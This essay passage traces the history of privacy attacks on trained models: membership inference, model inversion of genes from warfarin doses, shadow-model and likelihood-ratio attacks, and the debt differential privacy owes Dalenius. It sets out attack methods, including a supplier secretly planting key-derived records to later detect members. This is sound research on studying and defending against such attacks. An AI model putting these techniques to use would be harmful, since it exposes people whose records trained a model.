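Dalenius compared what can be learned about a person with and without a data release, whereas membership inference compares people inside the training data with people outside it. The second comparison is close to the one behind differential privacy, but it leaves out harms that Dalenius's definition includes. A model that let any employer predict pregnancy from shopping habits would be perfectly private by this measure if it worked equally well on all shoppers, whether or not their records were in the training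 data.

### Genes inferred from a dose

The warfarin study that Francis and Wagner discussed had raised the same issue two years earlier. The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) took a model that predicts the dose from a patient's genes, age, height and other details, and ran it in reverse to infer patients' genes. They called this model inversion. It is a form of attribute inference, in which an attacker infers a missing item in someone's record.

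An attacker who knows a patient's actual dose and some background details, but not the patient's genes, can run the dosing model once for each possible gene variant and compare the predicted doses with the actual one. The attacker then weights each variant by how common it is and chooses the most likely. This method identified the right variant in up to 58 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for guesses made without the model. By Dalenius's definition, this improvement of up to 22 percentage points is disclosure.

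Most of what the attack did was population inference, as Francis and Wagner noted. Fredrikson and colleagues reported that the attack was about 4 percent more accurate for patients in the training data. A model trained to predict patients' genes from their other details did only about 5 percent better than the attack, which suggests that both relied on the same medical relationship.

Frank McSherry replied in a 2016 blog post, "Statistical inference considered harmful". As Shokri and colleagues report his argument, model inversion need not breach anyone's privacy, because the link between genes and dose is a scientific fact that holds for all patients, whether or not the researchers had their records. The attack's small advantage on patients in the training data is also hard to use, because an attacker could measure it only if he already knew everyone's genes and who was in the data.

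Fredrikson and colleagues also retrained the model with differential privacy. At ε of 1 or less, the attack could no longer predict the genes accurately, and it did no better on training patients than on others. But in simulated clinical trials, doses from models with ε of 5 or less increased the risk of death and other bad outcomes by up to 26 percent compared with giving everyone a standard starting dose. The noise needed to hide any one of 2,644 patients also obscured the relationship between genes and dose, which doctors needed. That is why differential privacy stopped population inference here, although it is not designed to.

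### Membership advantage and overfitting

Two members of the warfarin team, Fredrikson and Somesh Jha, later helped to define these risks more exactly. Yeom, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, describe an experiment in which someone trains a model and then flips a coin. Depending on the result, they give the attacker either a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same population, and the attacker has to say which it is. His membership advantage is

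advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate,

where the true positive rate is the share of training records that he labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of fresh records that he wrongly labels as members. An attacker who guesses has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1.

Overfitting gives an advantage even to an attacker who simply labels a record as a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. The attack's true positive rate is the model's accuracy on training records, and its false positive rate is the model's accuracy on new records, so its advantage is the gap between the two. Against the Google purchase model with 100 classes, the advantage is about 0.34. The shadow-model attack had an advantage of about 0.92, so the confidence values contributed a great deal.

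The same rule explains why a model leaks membership even if it returns only the most likely class. If a model correctly classifies nearly all its training records and 66 percent of new ones, the simple attacker's precision is about 1/(1 + 0.66), or 60 percent. Shokri and colleagues measured the same precision on their purchase model when it returned only the class.

Another attack by Yeom and colleagues uses the model's loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is and which training is meant to reduce. The attacker labels a record as a member if its loss is below the average training loss, which developers often publish. On image classifiers, this attack found the same share of members as the shadow-model attack, with somewhat lower precision, and needed only one query and no shadow models.

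Overfitting is therefore enough to expose members, but Yeom and colleagues proved that it is not necessary. They imagined a dishonest supplier whose training software secretly adds a few artificial records to the training data for every real one, using a secret key to calculate their contents and labels from the real record. Anyone with the key can calculate the artificial records that would belong to a given person, submit them and check whether the model returns the planted labels. In their test on a classifier of handwritten digits, the model's accuracy on training images and new images differed by less than 2 points, but the attacker's advantage exceeded 0.9.

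Yeom and colleagues also proved that differential privacy limits the advantage to *e*<sup>ε</sup> − 1. This limit is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1, but above ε = 0.69 it exceeds 1 and has no effect. Combining the bounds on both kinds of error gives a tighter limit of (*e*<sup>ε</sup> − 1)/(*e*<sup>ε</sup> + 1), which is 0.46 at ε = 1.

For attribute inference, they considered two definitions of advantage. One compares an attacker who has the model with one who does not, as Dalenius's definition does. They rejected this definition for their analysis because, under it, a model that captures a general trend more accurately would count as a greater threat to its training data. They instead compared the attacker's success on training records with success on the rest of the population, much as Francis and Wagner later proposed for statistics generally.

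Under this definition, any advantage in attribute inference yields an equal advantage in membership inference. The attacker takes a complete record, uses the model to infer one item from the rest, and labels the record a member if the inference is right. For warfarin, the gap of 4 percentage points would give a membership advantage of about 0.04. The attack on genes was therefore strong by Dalenius's comparison and very weak by the one Yeom and colleagues preferred.

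### Counting false alarms

Researchers usually judged these attacks by their average accuracy until Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that this measure could be misleading. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1 percent of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while another is right 50.05 percent of the time about every user. Both have the same average accuracy, even though the first completely exposes some people and the second is useless.

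Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier on 25,000 small pictures from the standard CIFAR-10 collection and tested the attack that takes a low loss as a sign of membership. It was right 60 percent of the time. But of the 1 percent of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, only 48 percent were. None of the 1 percent with the highest loss were members. The attack was good at identifying nonmembers but useless for identifying members. In the town where four residents shared the same characteristics, the most common disclosure was also that a woman had not been in the sample.

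A low loss is weak evidence of membership because some records are easy to classify. Any good model has a low loss on a clear picture of an aeroplane, whether or not the picture was in its training data. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack therefore estimates how the model would treat a particular record in each case. It trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without it. It converts each model's confidence *p* in the correct class into a score, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because these scores roughly follow a normal distribution. The attacker then compares how probable the target model's score is under the distribution for models trained with the record and the distribution for those trained without it.

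Suppose the target model gives each of two pictures a confidence of 99 percent, which corresponds to a score of about 4.6. Suppose also that scores vary with a standard deviation of 1. The first picture is unusual. Models trained without it give it an average score of 2, and models trained with it give it 6. A score of 4.6 is about 11 times as probable if the picture was in the training data. The second picture is easy, and its average scores are 5.8 without it and 6 with it. The same score is then slightly more probable if the picture was not in the training data.

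The DNA tests used the same kind of ratio, which their attacker could calculate directly because he knew how averages behave. Nobody has a comparable formula for a neural network, so an attacker has to estimate the ratio by experiment. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their tests. Each CIFAR classifier took about six minutes to train, so training 256 would take roughly 26 hours on the same equipment.

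They recommended reporting the share of members that an attack finds while it wrongly flags very few outsiders. The choice of measure changes the ranking of the attacks, as their results on CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes of picture, show:

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found when 0.1% of outsiders are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss (Yeom and colleagues) | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 74.5% | 1.6% |
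| Outliers only (Long and others) | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| Likelihood ratio (Carlini and colleagues) | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The attack by Long and others makes confident predictions only about the 10 percent of records that are least like any other. It looks almost worthless on average, but it finds more members than the two attacks above it. Statisticians had worried about outliers because readers could recognize them in a file, whereas a model exposes outliers because they change its parameters more than ordinary records do.

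A small average gap between a model's accuracy on its training records and on new ones does not protect such people. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classified about 90 percent of new pictures, while one trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, managed only 65 percent. But at the strictest setting, where the attack wrongly flagged 1 non-member in 100,000, it found more members of the CIFAR-10 training data than of the ImageNet data.

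### Language models

A language model, which learns from text to predict the next word, is much harder to attack in this way. Carlini and colleagues trained a small one on about half a million sentences, going through them 20 times. Their attack identified 1.4 percent of the training sentences while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the sentences not used in training. At the same false-positive rate, it identified 8.4 percent of the training pictures for CIFAR-10 and 27.6 percent for CIFAR-100.

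*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that the standard test is often impractical for large models, because estimating how many members an attack finds at a very low false-alarm rate requires training too many models. Attacks that apply one threshold to every text need less computation, but like the low-loss attack, they cannot reliably distinguish a predictable sentence that was never in the training data from an unpredictable one that was.

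Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, cite two studies in which membership inference attacks barely outperformed random guessing on large models trained on large and varied datasets. They also cite evidence that attacks produce many false alarms if the attacker's reference data differ from the training data. This will often be a problem when a company has adapted a language model to its own private documents, since an attacker is unlikely to have similar ones.

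Average attack accuracy close to guessing does not prove that every document is safe, as the example of the two attacks with equal accuracy shows. Earlier researchers planted random sequences in the training text of language models and found that the models memorized them early in training. Standard measures against overfitting did not prevent this, but differentially private training did. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, objects that random sequences are likely to be outliers, so the result is pessimistic. The objection is fair for ordinary sentences, but a medical record number or an unusual name in a training document may also be an outlier.

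### Whether a person can deny it

Some specialists in statistical disclosure consider the danger of membership inference exaggerated, even for smaller models. Domingo-Ferrer imagines that Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in a model's training data. She knows a few facts about him, and she learns from an attack that a record matching those facts was in the data. If the data are only a sample of the population, the record may belong to someone else with the same characteristics, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data cover the whole population, Alice already knew that Neil was in them, so she learns nothing from the attack.

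Alice might still use the attack to discover some other fact about Neil. Domingo-Ferrer replies that she can be sure of it only if the data are exhaustive and every matching record has the same value for that fact. Jebreel and colleagues call the whole dilemma the membership paradox and argue that it holds no matter how good an attack becomes.

The first half of the argument is the 1970s case for sampling, which Fellegi and Phillips relied on. Domingo-Ferrer himself makes the connection to sampling, citing the finding that the smaller the sample, the less likely a person who is unique in it is to be unique in the population.

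Sampling protected people in two ways. A reader did not know who had taken part, and might not be able to tell similar people apart. A successful membership attack removes the first protection. The second depends on how much the attacker knows. Alice has only a few facts, whereas the attackers in Shokri's and Carlini's experiments have the complete record. A record in the Texas data has 6,170 yes/no items, and hardly anyone else is likely to match all of them, so Neil could not plausibly say that the record belonged to somebody else, only that the attack had made a mistake.

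Jebreel and colleagues answer that an attacker who knows so much is unrealistic. That is a good objection if the attacker wants to learn another item in the record, because he already has nearly all of them, but it does not apply if the secret is membership itself. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that if everyone in the training data has a certain disease, learning that Neil was included reveals that he has it, even if the records do not mention the disease.

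This concession seems to me to undo the paradox for disease cohorts, because the word "population" changes its meaning.

A register of every HIV patient in a region lists only some of the region's residents, so an outsider does not know who is in it. If he learns that someone is in it, he learns that the person has HIV. The same is true of a sample of the patients.

An inference can harm someone even if they can plausibly deny it. Suppose 1 percent of a town's residents have a disease, and a model is trained only on data from people who have it. An attacker knows a few facts about Neil that also fit three other residents, and a perfect attack shows that exactly one record with those facts was in the training data. Neil can truthfully say that the record is three times as likely to be someone else's. But the attacker's estimate of the probability that Neil has the disease has risen from 1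 percent to about 26 percent, and an insurer would not ignore that increase.

Domingo-Ferrer requires an inference to be "unequivocal". Dalenius's definition required only that a reader be able to determine something more accurately, and the 1978 committee counted a probability of 0.93 as a form of disclosure. The committee also let agencies tolerate such disclosures. A critic can reasonably take the same approach and call a weak inference acceptable, but that is a judgement about harm and does not follow from the inference being uncertain.

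### Testing the attacks against realistic conditions

Jebreel and colleagues also reviewed how well the attacks work in practice. Regulators such as Britain's Information Commissioner's Office treat membership inference as a possible breach of confidentiality, and developers may respond with defences that make their models less accurate. The review covers 13 influential attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and sets five conditions for an attack to be a realistic threat. One concerns the training data, which must be exhaustive and must let the attacker infer a sensitive value with certainty from facts he could plausibly know. The other four concern the model and the attack:

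| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's accuracy on old and new records differs by at most 10 points | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| The model's accuracy is within 5 percent of the best available | 12 of 50 |
| At least 95 percent of the records flagged are members, if 10 percent of those tested are | 16 of 61 |
| The attack needs few extra models and queries | 5 of 13 attacks were cheap or moderately expensive |

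No attack met all four conditions on any dataset. The review finds that researchers have mostly attacked models that nobody would deploy, often because they trained the models on half of a small dataset and kept the rest for the shadow models. It also reports that attacks often flag different records when someone retrains the same model, which makes any single result less trustworthy.

The condition on computation is harder to accept, because it classes any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding. That is reasonable for a large language model, but for a small classifier, training even the 256 models in the likelihood ratio attack would take about a day. Some organizations also cannot avoid overfitting by collecting more data. A hospital that studies a rare disease may have only a few hundred patients, and its model may well be overfitted.

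Jebreel and colleagues suggest two alternatives to differential privacy, which are training on a sample and making sure that people with similar characteristics have different sensitive values. In a disease cohort, sampling would reduce the number of people exposed, but varying the sensitive values cannot work because everyone in the data has the disease.

### How common members are

The condition that 10 percent of the records tested are members is important because researchers usually test attacks on equal numbers of members and outsiders. In reality, outsiders are usually far more common, and they produce more false alarms. If a fraction *b* of the records tested are members, then

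precision = *b* × TPR / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The precision is also what the attacker should believe, after a positive result, about the chance that the record is a member. The table applies the formula to three published results:

| Attack | Members found | Outsiders flagged | Precision if 50% are members | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
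| Shadow models, Google purchase model | 99.4% | 6.9% | 94% | 62% | 13% | 1.4% |
| Likelihood ratio, CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 96% | 69% |
| Likelihood ratio, small language model | 0.09% | 0.001% | 99% | 91% | 48% | 8% |

The purchase data show the effect without any assumption about the share of members, because 10,000 of the 197,324 customers were known to be in the training data. At the published error rates, an attacker who tested every customer would correctly flag about 9,900 members and wrongly flag about 12,900 non-members, so most of the flags would be wrong.

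A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. This factor is about 14 for the attack on the purchase model and 2,200 for the likelihood ratio attack on CIFAR-10. Differential privacy with parameter ε would limit the factor to *e*<sup>ε</sup>, so a factor of 2,200 is possible only if ε is at least 7.7.

The right starting probability of membership depends on whom the attacker is testing and why. In Nergiz and colleagues' example, 7 percent of people had diabetes, and a research file contained 4 percent of the population, all of them diabetic. If an employer tested a job applicant against a model trained on that file, using an attack as accurate as the one on the purchase model, a positive result would mean about a 37 percent chance that the applicant was in the file. But it would also raise the employer's estimate that the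 applicant had diabetes from 7 to about 39 percent. An attack can therefore do a good deal of damage even when most of its positive results are wrong.

False positives matter even more when membership inference is used to accuse someone. De Cristofaro (2020) points out in *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* that regulators could use it as evidence that a company trained a model on personal data without a legal basis. A regulator testing records that the company probably never had would need an extremely low false positive rate to be confident in any match.

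### Old notions and their counterparts

Most of the ideas that statisticians and database researchers developed in the 1970s have a counterpart for trained models, but none of the counterparts is exact:

| Notion of the 1970s | Counterpart for a trained model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Published table or answer to a query | Prediction for a submitted record | An agency chooses which figures to publish, but a developer does not choose what the parameters reveal |
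| Disclosure in Dalenius's sense | Model inversion | Membership advantage leaves out whatever the model reveals about everyone |
| Extra-objective data | The target's record and the data for shadow models | An attacker can sometimes create the data for shadow models by querying the target model |
| Tracker | Comparison with shadow models | A tracker gives an exact value, and the comparison gives only a probability |
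| Minimum number of people in a cell | Enough training records in each class | An unusual record can be exposed even in a large class |
| Rounded counts | Rounded confidence values | A model can leak membership even if it returns only the most likely class |
| Secrecy about who was in the sample | Training on a sample | Membership inference is an attempt to break that secrecy |

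## How far the early work influenced the later attacks

Calling early work a "precursor" can mean that it contained an idea found in later work, or that it led someone to develop that idea. The first can be true without the second, because researchers who face the same problem often reach similar answers without having read one another. The best evidence of influence is what the later researchers cited and what they wrote about the origins of their work. This evidence is imperfect, because people cite works they have barely read and leave out ideas so familiar that they no longer associate them with an author.

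### The attacks came through genetics

The attacks on published averages began with Homer and colleagues, who cited 21 works, all on forensic DNA or genetics. The oldest is from 1988, and none is by Fellegi, Dalenius, Denning or Schlörer. Homer and colleagues wrote that both fields basically assumed nobody could identify individuals from pooled data, and they called their own finding counter-intuitive. By then, statistical agencies had spent decades withholding totals that could expose someone. The geneticists who published frequencies, partly to mask individual records, seem not to have known this, or not to have thought it relevant to averages over thousands of people. The agencies' manuals might not have helped them much, because under a rule about small cells, almost all of these averages could still have been published.

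In 2015 Dwork and colleagues strengthened Homer's attack, adapting their mathematics from research on piracy. A year later Shokri and colleagues wrote that membership inference was "essentially the same" as the well-known problem of identifying a person's data in a mixed pool, though their attacker had a model of unknown structure instead of explicit statistics. The attack on trained models therefore developed from work on crime-scene DNA, by way of genome studies, and no statistical agency was involved.

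Shokri and colleagues wanted to protect the people whose records had trained a model, and they related this aim to the original goals of differential privacy. If the work of the 1970s influenced them at all, it was probably through differential privacy.

### What the founders of differential privacy cited

In her 2006 article Dwork cited four early works, and Dwork and Naor cited the same four for the same purposes in 2010:

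| Early work | What they cited it for |
|---|---|
| Dalenius, 1977 | The goal that they proved impossible |
| Dobkin and colleagues, 1979 | Definitions of compromise that they considered too narrow |
| Denning, 1980 | The early work "closest in spirit" to their own |
| Adam and Wortmann, 1989 | A survey of techniques |

Neither list includes Fellegi, Schlörer or the article on the general tracker. From Denning's work, they chose her proposal to answer queries from random samples. They did not explain the choice, but her method was closer to theirs than those of most of her contemporaries. She altered every answer at random and calculated how much an attacker could still learn, instead of trying to recognize dangerous queries.

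Dwork and Naor wrote that the security researchers' effort seemed to have been "abandoned for over two decades". That roughly matches the gap between Denning's proposal and Dinur and Nissim's 2003 result, but it overstates the gap for the field as a whole. Chin and Özsoyoğlu published their audit expert in 1982, and Adam and Wortmann were still comparing methods in 1989. Statisticians never stopped, and in 1998 the *Journal of Official Statistics* devoted an entire issue to disclosure.

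Dwork credited the revival of the subject among computer scientists to a 2000 article by Rakesh Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant on mining data without seeing the original records, and to a set of "spectacular privacy compromises" by Latanya Sweeney. In the 1990s Sweeney matched supposedly anonymous hospital records to a public voter list and identified the governor of Massachusetts among the patients. The 1978 committee had described this kind of matching but was reassured by how expensive it was. Computer scientists returned to the subject because Sweeney had done it cheaply to a well-known person. There is no record that rereading the committee's report prompted them.

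Dwork's interest came from conversations with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, and Kobbi Nissim introduced her to systems that answer queries with noise. On the project page for its *database privacy* research, Microsoft wrote that the problem had a "venerable history" in several disciplines and that the company was revisiting private data analysis from the perspective of modern cryptography. The founders knew of the older literature, but they treated it mainly as proof that the problem was still open and brought their tools from elsewhere.

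### Did Dalenius lead to differential privacy?

In a short appendix on the history of differential privacy, Tschantz and colleagues single out two early works by statisticians, Dalenius's article and a 1965 article by S. L. Warner. Warner invented randomized response, a way to ask embarrassing questions. In one version, a private random device tells each respondent either to answer truthfully, with probability three-quarters, or to give the opposite answer. If 40 percent of people say yes, the true share is about 30 percent, because three-quarters of 30 plus a quarter of 70 is 40. No single answer proves the respondent's true answer, because a yes is only three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. That ratio corresponds to an ε of about 1.1.

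Tschantz and colleagues regard Warner's and Dalenius's articles as prototypes of two later schools. Warner's method limits what a person's own answer can reveal, as differential privacy does. Dalenius's definition counts anything a reader can infer about a person as disclosure. This is closer to the concerns of researchers who have objected since 2011 that differential privacy allows inferences from the records of relatives or neighbours. But Tschantz and colleagues judge that both early works "appear to have had little impact" on how these schools formed more than 25 years later. They add that they took no part in those formative years and would welcome corrections.

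Dwork, who did take part, gave an account that only partly fits this judgement. She wrote in her acknowledgements that the impossibility result had motivated differential privacy, and that result ruled out the goal she attributed to Dalenius. If so, his article did have an effect, by stating an aim that turned out to be unattainable.

The dates limit how much influence Dalenius can have had. In March 2006, four months before Dwork presented her article, she, McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith presented a closely related definition, ε-indistinguishability, and the method of adding noise in proportion to a query's sensitivity. Researchers had been developing these techniques since 2003. Dwork and Naor could also have reached the goal they proved impossible without Dalenius, by applying the idea of semantic security from ciphers to databases. They did not say whether they started from his article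 or found it afterwards. He may have contributed little more than an early and respectable name for a question that cryptographers would have asked anyway.

### How a definition became a demand

Dalenius's definition describes what disclosure is, and officials must decide whether to tolerate it. In his 1977 article, as quoted by Tschantz and colleagues, he called the elimination of disclosure "not operationally feasible". He and Thomas Jabine of the Social Security Administration were the two main contributors to the chapter of the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's report that contains the definition.

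Fienberg and McIntyre first presented their review of data swapping at a memorial session for Dalenius in 2003. They took from his work the principle that an agency should decide on a release by assessing the probability of disclosure. They also cited a 1988 monograph in which he noted that essentially no release is free of this risk, which managers had to weigh and respondents had to understand. They found that, within his own field, many people who described data swapping had already misunderstood the original argument or extended it in ways inconsistent with it.

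A year after they published the review, Dwork wrote that Dalenius had "articulated a desideratum", meaning something people want. The word turned his description of an event into a wish that the event should never happen. Cryptographers define security by what an attacker must not be able to do, so a cryptographer would naturally read a careful account of disclosure as an account of what a good system prevents. Dwork and Naor kept her sentence in 2010 and introduced it with the words "the following desideratum", which made it look more like a quotation, although they did not put it in quotation marks.

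Most computer scientists probably know Dalenius through that sentence. By 2024 the publisher counted 1,862 citations of Dwork's article. Dalenius's 1977 article appeared in a Swedish journal, *Statistisk tidskrift*. Its pages are listed as 429–222 in Dwork's own copy of her reference list and as 222–429 in the publisher's version. Dwork and Naor corrected them to 429–444.

Shokri and colleagues described the "Dalenius desideratum" as a notion known in statistical disclosure control, and cited only the impossibility proof there. The statisticians who remembered Dalenius at the memorial session credited him with nearly the opposite view. Tschantz and colleagues printed his definition accurately in their appendix, but in their main text they attributed to him statistical nondisclosure, which requires a reader's beliefs to be exactly the same before and after the release.

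In January 2026, Watson's *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* presented Dwork's paraphrase, word for word, as a quotation from Dalenius. The sentence does not appear in the definition that the 1978 committee printed, or in the passages of the 1977 article reproduced by Duncan and Lambert and by Tschantz and colleagues. It also conflicts with what Dalenius says in that article about eliminating disclosure. Watson, or a source that Watson used, probably mistook Dwork's summary for Dalenius's own words.

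Watson also writes that Dalenius defined three modes of disclosure: identity, attribute and inferential. Duncan and Lambert distinguished these in 1989, and the 1978 report uses other names for its types, such as exact, approximate and probability-based. Watson describes inferential disclosure as being able to guess a characteristic more accurately than before, which is much closer to what Dalenius wrote than the sentence in quotation marks. The paper's abstract goes further and credits him with "impossibility results", though the main text attributes the proof to Dwork.

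Watson's illustration of the proof also changes its subject to membership. In it, a database of 1,000 patients reveals that 52 percent of them smoke, and a reader who knows that a woman called Alice very probably smokes is supposed to conclude that her record must be in the database. That doesn't follow, because if 520 of the 1,000 smoke and Alice is one of them, removing her leaves 519 of 999, which still rounds to 52 percent. In Dwork's example, the harm falls on Terry Gross whether or not the database includes her. By retelling Dalenius's problem as one of membership inference, Watson makes Dalenius look like a more direct precursor of the attacks than the historical record supports.

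Such mistakes are common, and Watson's paper contains another. It credits a 2011 study by Perry with the finding that zip code, birth date and gender identify people 87 percent of the time, a figure Sweeney had published in 2000. The error about Dalenius matters more because it reverses his position. Readers who believe he demanded perfect secrecy will think the impossibility proof refuted official statisticians, who had mostly accepted the proof's practical conclusion before 1980.

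### What each group was missing

In 2006 Dwork wrote that, to her knowledge, rigorous definitions of privacy and models of the attacker "are not features" of the statisticians' literature. In 2010 Dwork and Naor softened this to "not prominent features". The later wording is fairer, because Dalenius had a definition, the 1978 committee distinguished a search for one person from a fishing expedition, and in 1986 Duncan and Lambert represented a reader's beliefs as probabilities. But agencies mostly pictured a plausible snooper and asked whether a table would help him. They did not specify what an attacker might know and do and then try to prove that no strategy within those limits could succeed, so a rule designed against one snooper could fail against another who subtracted different totals.

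Early database researchers assumed an explicit attacker, who could ask any permitted question and combine the answers, but they defined the attacker's success too narrowly. For Dobkin and colleagues, an attacker succeeded only by determining someone's exact value, so a system that let him narrow a salary to within a few dollars would have counted as secure. Dwork and Naor called such guarantees insufficiently general, because cryptography had since shown how dangerous partial leaks could be.

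Duncan and Lambert published a measure of partial leakage, called knowledge gain, twenty years before differential privacy. Neither Dwork in 2006 nor Dwork and Naor in 2010 cited it. It would not have met their needs, because it requires an assumption about what the reader believed beforehand, which differential privacy avoids. But it would have shown them that statisticians had been working on the same question.

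Cryptographers knew how several parties could jointly compute a result from their private data without revealing anything else, but this doesn't help if the result itself reveals private information about someone. Dwork and Naor pointed out that they were instead asking which results were acceptable to compute at all, a question agency officials had faced with every table they approved.

Machine learning researchers took their precisely defined attacker from cryptography and soon had good measures of the attacker's success, but they had much less experience in judging whether that success would matter. Shokri and colleagues considered what a patient's presence in a disease model would reveal, and they measured how much each defence reduced accuracy. But many later tests used collections of small pictures, where nobody is harmed if an attacker learns that a photograph of an aeroplane was in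 the training data. The officials of 1978 had tried to weigh harm against usefulness before approving a table.

That way of judging a risk reached the study of membership inference largely through critics of the attacks. Josep Domingo-Ferrer, a co-author of the European handbook on disclosure control, applied the old argument about sampling to the attacks in 2025, about nine years after Shokri and colleagues devised theirs. By then, the newer research had also influenced official statistics. The US Census Bureau had protected its 2020 tables with differentially private noise, and official statisticians in Switzerland would soon use an attacker's belief about membership to measure the risk of a release.
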